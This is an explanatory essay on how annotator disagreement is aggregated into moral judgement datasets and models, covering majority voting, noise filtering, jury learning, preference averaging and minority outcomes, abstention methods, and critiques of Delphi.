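*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) states that majority voting assumes all annotators are equally reliable and their errors are random. These assumptions suit accidental errors such as misclicks, but not a group of annotators who consistently disagree with the majority.

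Some projects also discard items without a majority, which makes the most contested items the least likely to reach the training data. With four annotators and two possible answers, this rule removes 38% of the items on which the population splits evenly, but only 5% of those on which it splits 90 to 10.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measures how well majority labels match individual annotators' labels. In a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for "disgust". These low scores may overstate the disagreement, because kappa can be low for a rare label even when people mostly agree. In a dataset of positive and negative sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority.

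In the sentiment data, white annotators had an average agreement of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. The standard deviation within each racial group was over 0.25, much larger than the 0.05 gap between the group averages. Majority voting can also hide the views of groups with few annotators, such as older adults. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues note that older adults' views on ageing can differ from those of crowd workers, who are mostly younger.

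Each story in the Anecdotes has a single label, the verdict with the most votes. "Nobody is in the wrong" receives 9% of all votes but becomes a story's label only when it gets the most votes, so a reader who sees only the labels probably underestimates how many people hold this view. The dataset also includes the vote counts.

### Small groups and the overall score

Even with full vote shares, a model can be badly wrong about a small group with little effect on its overall score, because each group counts only in proportion to its size. For example, a model might predict that no members of a group would answer yes to a yes-or-no question when all of them would. If the group is 5% of the population, this error changes the predicted share for the whole population by 0.05 and adds at most 0.005 to the Brier score, provided the prediction for everyone else is right. A developer could improve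 the overall score more by removing a six-point error about the other 95%.

The text-only model of Fleisig and colleagues illustrates the risk. Its average error on a post's mean rating was 0.49 when the mean included every rater, but 0.76 when it included only members of the group the post targeted. Some of this gap is noise, since a mean of one or two ratings is harder to predict than a mean of five. Adding the raters' demographics and survey answers reduced the error for targeted groups to 0.59.

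### Carelessness and real disagreement

Keeping every label also makes the distribution wrong, because some labels are mistakes. If everyone in a population accepts an action, but one annotator in ten chooses at random between accepting and rejecting it, the expected vote is 95% for and 5% against, even though nobody in the population objects.

*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) also divides the labels that depart from the chosen answer into noise and genuine differences of experience or opinion. DisCo, the network that predicts vote shares from items and annotators, treats every label as an opinion, though Weerasooriya and colleagues admit that some annotators are almost certainly unreliable.

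Moral datasets contain errors. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) cites a worker who applied the label "sanctity" to the sentence "It's interesting to learn about the shows you watch". It is hard to think of a moral outlook that would explain this label. The paper suggests that Social Chemistry may also contain considerable noise, since its annotators received only short descriptions of each moral concern and nobody checked their labels by hand.

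Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, removed suspicious annotations from three datasets of moral language, and the resulting classifiers performed better. One of their two measures of noise was the entropy of an item's labels. Entropy is also high when careful annotators disagree, so filtering by entropy cannot separate noise from real disagreement. Better classification justifies the filter when the goal is to assign one label per text, but not when it is to predict disagreement.

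Repeated questions provide better evidence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier work on kidney allocation to 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session included the same six pairs of patients twice, among many other pairs. Participants changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs. The order of the two patients was random, so someone who always clicked on the left would look inconsistent. Someone who guessed would choose the same patient in all six presentations of a pair only 3% of the time, so a person who gives a minority answer all six times is very probably not guessing.

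Inconsistency is harder to interpret. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over time by considering fewer features of the patients, while others changed unpredictably. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer should respect a real change of mind but ignore fatigue, and can't tell the two apart from choices alone. Since careful people also waver on hard cases, it seems safer to judge reliability from repeated easy pairs. The method also requires repeated sessions, and only a third of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three. Those who did may have been unusually diligent.

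Explanations can help where repetition is too expensive. The 2025 study by Fleisig and colleagues mentions VariErr, a method in which annotators give a reason for each label and later judge whether the reasons support the labels. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejects it. For the car story, "he needed the car that weekend" would reveal a misreading, while "family should help each other" would reveal a disagreement. But annotators can invent a respectable reason for a label they chose carelessly, so explanations are better for detecting misreadings than for proving sincerity.

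Skorski and Landowska instead use a Bayesian model. For each annotator it estimates a table of how often that person gives each answer when a given category is the true one. If *π_k* is how common category *k* is, the probability that a text belongs to it is

$$P(z = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk}(y_j)$$

where *θ_jk*(*y_j*) is the chance that annotator *j* gives the answer *y_j* when the true category is *k*. This improves on a simple vote because it takes habits into account. If someone hardly ever uses the label "purity", the model learns that their failure to use it is weak evidence.

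But the model still assumes one true category per text. If both categories are equally common, every annotator is right 80% of the time, and two out of three see no moral concern in a tweet, the probability that there is none is 80%. If 20 out of 30 see none, the vote share is the same, but the odds in favor of no moral concern rise to about a million to one. The model estimates how likely a category is to be correct rather than what share of people would choose it, and it treats the ten dissenting judgements as errors.

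The same assumption affects the paper's main result. Skorski and Landowska report that human annotators missed 52.7% of moral content on average, compared with 19.4% for three language models from 2024 and 2025. An annotator with a narrower idea of harm counts as having missed the harm. That may be reasonable when the question is what a tweet expresses, since some readings are better than others. It would be much harder to defend when the question is whether the man should have lent his sister the car.

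Builders of moral judgement datasets can check for carelessness without relying on anyone's opinion, for example by asking factual questions about the story, measuring reading time and repeating easy items. They can also mark suspicious labels instead of deleting them, so that others can check whether removing those labels changes the result.

### Prejudice in an accurate prediction

None of these repairs removes prejudice from a population's judgements. If 30% of people see nothing wrong with a racist insult, a perfectly accurate model will predict that 30% of people see nothing wrong with it.

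Sap and colleagues found signs of prejudice in PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector. They compared its scores for anti-Black posts with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. The correlation was stronger for raters who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than for those who scored low (0.17). The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and they call the analysis a pilot.

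Better data could correct that pattern if unbalanced annotation caused it, but not if it reflects a prejudice that the population really holds. In that case, leaving out the people who hold the prejudice would make the prediction inaccurate, while including them would pass their judgement on to any system that follows the prediction.

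## From a predicted distribution to a moral verdict

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of a population would accept a man's refusal to lend his sister his car and 40% would object. He still wouldn't know whether he should lend it. Getting from the prediction to a verdict requires a further rule, and different rules can give different verdicts from the same prediction.

### Following the majority

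The simplest rule is to output whatever more than half of people would choose, which here is "acceptable". It gives everyone's judgement equal weight and needs no information beyond the distribution. But when the split is nearly even, small errors can reverse the verdict. Ten random people from this population would produce a majority for "unacceptable" 17% of the time, and a tie 20% of the time. Russo and colleagues' method was off by an average of 11 percentage points on new dilemmas, enough to turn 60% into 49%.

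The 50% threshold is also a choice. Suppose the man minds one critic twice as much as he values one supporter. Refusing then makes sense only if more than two thirds of people would accept his refusal, so if 60% would, he should lend the car. The factor of two comes from his own priorities, which no survey could supply.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let a system's developer decide whose judgement counts. They argue that a developer making a decision usually needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people disagree.

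Their program predicts how each annotator in a dataset would judge a new item, using the text, the annotator's identity and the annotator's demographic groups. The developer allocates the seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. The program fills the seats at random with matching annotators, adds up their predicted votes, and repeats this many times with new jurors. It outputs the median jury's decision and how often other juries decided differently.

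In the car story, suppose half of the population owns a car, and 90% of owners and 30% of non-owners accept the refusal, which gives 60% overall. With six seats for each group, about 70% of juries would accept the refusal, 20% would tie and 10% would object. The median jury accepts it by seven votes to five. If the developer gives three of the owners' seats to non-owners, the median jury objects by seven votes to five. The program can search for the smallest change to a jury that reverses its verdict, which shows the developer how much the verdict depends on who is seated.

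Gordon and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, not moral dilemmas. Their dataset has 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. The method's average error in predicting a juror's rating was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. Eighteen moderators of online communities then chose their own juries. The share of non-white jurors on these juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times. These juries changed 14% of the decisions.

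The choice of jury can matter, but this doesn't show that the changed decisions were better. Gordon and colleagues suggest extra seats for women and Black people on a toxicity jury because they are common targets of harassment. A similar argument would support extra seats for people without cars, who are worse off when relatives refuse to lend theirs. Car owners could reply that the car is the brother's property. The program can't settle that dispute. A developer could also use it to pick jurors who will give the verdict the developer wants.

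### Voting with learned preferences

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed to automate ethical decisions by learning people's preferences and letting the learned preferences vote. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 players of the Moral Machine, the online game about self-driving cars. Their method has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes, each described by features such as the number of victims and their ages.
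2. A program learns how much weight each voter gives to each feature. An outcome's score for that voter is the weighted sum of its features.
3. The program averages the voters' weights.
4. In a new dilemma, the outcome with the highest average score wins.

The scores also imply probabilities. If outcome *a* scores μ*ₐ* and outcome *b* scores μ*_b*, the chance that a voter prefers *a* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi(\mu_a - \mu_b)$$

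where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 0.25 corresponds to 60%. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under this model, many common voting rules accept the outcome with the highest score as a winner. A designer therefore doesn't have to choose between rules that can conflict in real elections. This harmony comes from the assumed shape of the disagreement, though, and real voters may not disagree in that shape.

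Averaging can also overturn a majority. Suppose six readers of the car story lean towards accepting the refusal, with a lead of 0.3 each, and four are firmly against it, with a lead of 1.0 each. The average is (6 × 0.3 − 4 × 1.0)/10 = −0.22, so the system would output "unacceptable". A reader with a lead of 0.3 picks their preferred answer 62% of the time, and one with a lead of 1.0 picks it 84% of the time. The method therefore gives more influence to people who choose consistently. That may be desirable if their consistency comes from careful thought, but it can also come from applying one crude rule to everything.

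Noothigattu and colleagues intend the vote only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law does not settle the matter. Still, they maintain that a machine can make such decisions even though people have not agreed on ethical principles. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) contrasts this with the game's original purpose, which was purely descriptive according to Awad. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that this line of work does not directly equate a "credible" decision with an ethical one. The four steps yield the outcome players would prefer on average, but showing that a car ought to bring it about requires a separate argument.

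### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how often a minority gets its way when a system averages preferences. In their model, a minority *D* makes up a share α of the population and a majority *A* makes up the rest. Everyone in a group has the same preferences. Each group's weights form a vector θ of length 1, and the angle between the two vectors measures how much the groups differ. If the outcomes to compare are random, the groups disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle divided by 180°. The system uses the direction of the average,

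$$\theta_C \propto \alpha\,\theta_D + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A$$

and the minority wins this share of the disputes:

$$\frac{\angle(\theta_C, \theta_A)}{\angle(\theta_D, \theta_A)}$$

The formula gives these results for minorities of two sizes:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 39.8% | 19.6% |
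| 90° | 50% | 37.4% | 15.6% |
| 150° | 83% | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| 170° | 94% | 11.0% | 1.9% |

With averaging, the minority in this model always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and it does worst when the two groups disagree most. It still does better than it would if the groups voted on each dispute separately, because it would then lose every time.

The problem gets worse if people misreport their preferences to influence the result. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always exaggerate just enough to cancel the minority's influence. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any equilibrium where each group gives a fixed report and neither can gain by changing it. Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is 138° for a 40% minority. Beyond that angle, at least one group always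 has a reason to change its report.

Visitors to a game website had little reason to vote strategically and could hardly have known what everyone else preferred. Strategic voting would be a more realistic concern if a carmaker announced that the next round of votes would control its cars.

Feffer and colleagues also consider *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences. A 40% minority then wins 40% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. For the car story, this rule outputs "acceptable" with 60% probability, which is the same as sampling a verdict from the predicted distribution. Two brothers in identical situations could therefore receive opposite verdicts. Economists have objected that the rule leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked.

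### Showing the split

A system can also report the 60 and the 40 and leave the decision to the man with the car.

Most evaluations of language models give no credit for this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the model's judgements with a reference answer, while only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. The paper argues that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct answer to use as a reference. A test based on majority labels penalises a model equally for objecting to the brother's refusal and for approving of burglary.

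However, a 60/40 split does not prove that both answers are reasonable. Some of the 40% may have misread the story, and on another question the minority might be expressing a prejudice. Showing the split also works only if someone is there to read it and has time to decide. There would be no time for that if a self-driving car's brakes failed.

### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain and leave contested items to a person. Systems usually abstain when their confidence is low, but this can miss items that divide people. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) adds a second model that estimates how a crowd would vote. The main model answers only if its distribution is close to that estimate.

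If the main model gives "acceptable" 90% for the car story and the crowd estimate is 60%, the total variation distance is 0.30. The system abstains if that exceeds a chosen threshold. But if the main model also gives 60%, the distance is zero and the verdict "acceptable" goes through, even though people are divided. To prevent this, Khurana and colleagues also tried adding the entropy of the main model's prediction to the distance:

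| Main model | Crowd estimate | Distance | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system would now abstain in both versions of the car story and answer only the clear case in the last row.

The experiments covered hate speech and natural language inference, not moral judgements. On the main hate speech test, the method did about as well as having the model abstain when its own confidence was low. It did better on three other hate speech datasets, but Khurana and colleagues report results for whichever set of annotators worked best on each one, which makes the method look better than it is. The advantage was clearest on ChaosNLI, where 100 people had judged each item. The system could answer 36% of those items with 90% accuracy, compared with 8% when it relied on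 its own confidence. The hate speech tests had only about 24 annotators, so the crowd estimate was presumably much rougher.

When a model abstains, someone else has to make the decision. This does little harm in the case of the car, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients still has to choose which one gets it.

### Models that rarely hesitate

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models on choices of this kind. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 14 scenarios, two patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Each model completed the full set 60 times.

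Across the scenarios, 17.3% of human choices differed from the most common choice. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%, evidently measured against each model's own usual choice, since some models often disagreed with people. When given the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most scenarios and the models almost never did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still far less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

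A population can be divided even when none of its members is undecided, as when 60% firmly choose one patient and 40% firmly choose the other. A model that never picks the coin flip may therefore match many individuals without matching the group. But a developer who relies on a model to flag cases that are too close to call will seldom see one flagged.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on the decisions of 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person for training and ten for testing. The accuracy of Qwen3, with 14 billion parameters, rose from 58% to 77% when the coin flip was not an option and from 45% to 66% when it was. A simple decision tree reached 78% and 64%, respectively. The tuned models did express indecision, but mostly in the wrong cases. In over 60% of the cases where they chose the coin flip, the person had made a definite choice, and the models missed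 more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgements

Delphi is the best-known system that outputs a verdict directly. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations that they assembled from four existing datasets: Social Chemistry (1.5 million), Moral Stories (144,000), Social Bias Frames (28,000) and ETHICS (21,000). In the datasets that include annotator demographics, the annotators were mainly educated white Americans.

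Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn the source material into 1.7 million questions and answers, so the entries are not separate human decisions. For example, a program took the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and also made the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind" as the right answer. About 478,000 entries are yes-or-no statements of this kind. The other 1.2 million or so are situations, some of which combine the same action with different background details.

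Each situation has one of three classes (positive, negative, or a matter of personal discretion) and a short text such as "it's rude". For some sources, a program picked the text at random from a handwritten list for that class, so the difference between "it's bad" and "it's wrong" may mean nothing in these cases. Delphi learned to produce one class and one text, so its output cannot show that people are split 60 to 40.

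Delphi responds to context. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Its accuracy on situations it had not seen was 92.8%. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%; with examples, GPT-3 reached 82.8%. All of these models are now old. The figures come from 1,000 test items, for which three crowdworkers voted on whether the answer was plausible. Opposite answers to a contested item can both be plausible, so 92.8% is not the share of people who would agree with Delphi. On the car story, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would contradict 40% of people.

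Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for biases by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of the 8,094 cases. The failure rate was 6.1% for identities based on wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people, and zero for those based on gender or sexual orientation. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi also applied American norms to other countries. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

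To reduce Delphi's failures, its developers trained a new version, Delphi+, on extra judgements about questions from users of a public demo. This cut the failures on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid version that combined Delphi's predictions with rules such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The hybrid did 3.7% better on difficult, morally charged questions but 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank.

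### The objections to Delphi

Talat and colleagues criticised the 2021 version of Delphi, and most of their objections concern the whole project of predicting moral verdicts from text.

Critics argue that some of the labels are not moral judgements. For example, Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but not immoral. Jiang and colleagues answer that they included both moral and social norms because psychologists have found no coherent line between them. This is a fair defence of including table manners, but not allergies, which involve neither kind of norm.

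Short descriptions also leave out context. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. A model can still correctly predict how people judge the written description, since that is what the annotators read. But if a user describes a real situation in one line and leaves out an important detail, the prediction may not match how people would judge the situation itself. Of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey, only three tested whether a model can detect when it needs more information.

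Talat and colleagues also hold that predicting a moral judgement means making one. Jiang and colleagues count their annotators' diversity as a strength, and it is one when the aim is to describe public opinion. But Delphi has to turn conflicting judgements into a single answer. Talat and colleagues say that if diversity were a virtue in such a system, the ideal system would contradict itself.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgements. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average comes close because the ox has a weight and the errors cancel. They deny that morality has an answer of this kind to measure. They add that prejudice against Roma people is widespread in Europe, and held by a majority in some areas, and that many people once defended slavery. A model trained on judgements from such a time or place would present the prejudices common there as correct.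 Strictly speaking, these examples undermine the denial, because they assume that the majority was wrong. They are stronger evidence that a crowd's errors do not always cancel.

The last two objections concern agency and accountability. Societies revise their morals through debate, and Talat and colleagues argue that a language model cannot take part because it lacks the agency and intention to communicate. It also can't answer for its verdicts. The crowdworkers could defend their own judgements, but they have no control over the new ones Delphi produces from them, and a person harmed by one may not know whom to challenge. The accountability objection seems stronger because it does not depend on what language models can understand. A company can reduce the problem by accepting responsibility for the system's output and allowing appeals.

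### Whether the model is only descriptive

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts people's judgements and does not prescribe moral truth. They do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank, and write that Delphi is certainly not ready to be an authoritative guide for everyday decisions. The public demo carried a warning not to use its outputs as advice for humans.

This is a good defence of the dataset and of research that compares predictions with judgements, but a much weaker defence of the answers themselves. Someone who asks whether they may skip a friend's wedding and reads "it's rude" learns nothing about who thinks so or how many do. A warning elsewhere on the page does not supply that information. Snoswell and colleagues write that people already use AI systems for moral advice, so this use is easy to foresee.

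Jiang and colleagues' own tests also go beyond description. They used Delphi to choose the more ethical continuation of a story, and they report that others have used it to steer programs away from harmful actions in text-based games. These may be good uses, but in each one a prediction determines what happens. The human rights test also assumes that everyone has the listed rights, whatever the annotators think. If some annotators would deny a right to homeless people, a purely descriptive model should predict that, and correcting the prediction makes the description less accurate. The correction is sensible because Jiang and colleagues want more from Delphi than an accurate description.

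So the reply fails once people take Delphi's output as advice. To remain descriptive, that output would have to show whose judgements Delphi predicts and how those judgements are split.

### Public judgement as evidence

Jiang and colleagues base their case for learning from the public on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to collect many people's judgements of particular cases and look for principles that explain them. This reduces the influence of any one thinker's theory, including the researcher's. Rawls later added that the principles should also correct the judgements. In this method, *reflective equilibrium*, a person revises a principle if it has unacceptable results in a clear case, and gives up a common judgement if it conflicts with a well-supported principle.

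Noothigattu and colleagues also quote a statistical argument suggesting that combining many people's moral views can cancel out individual mistakes. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, and each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of finding it. The majority will be right 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 2% of the time. Adding more people pushes the first figure toward 100% and the second toward 0%. We can't tell from the vote which situation applies, because in both cases about 60 people choose one answer and 40 the other.

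A separate argument for giving weight to public judgement is that people should have a say in the rules they live under. It holds even where the public may be mistaken, as in elections, but only if people know what they are voting on and can change the result later. Talat and colleagues call the attempt to derive norms from existing judgements "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part or object. Most people in the datasets were judging a stranger's story or doing a paid task, not voting on how a machine should treat others. Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion alongside voting, which could at least reveal reasons that a count of answers omits.

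Public judgement seems most useful as a check. If someone's principle implies that the brother did something monstrous, but nearly everyone finds his refusal acceptable, that is a reason to re-examine the principle. A 60/40 split gives much less guidance. It suggests that the question is harder than it looked and that the brother should find out why the 40% object. Perhaps they noticed that his sister had lent him her own car the month before. That fact would bear on what he should do even if only one reader had noticed it.
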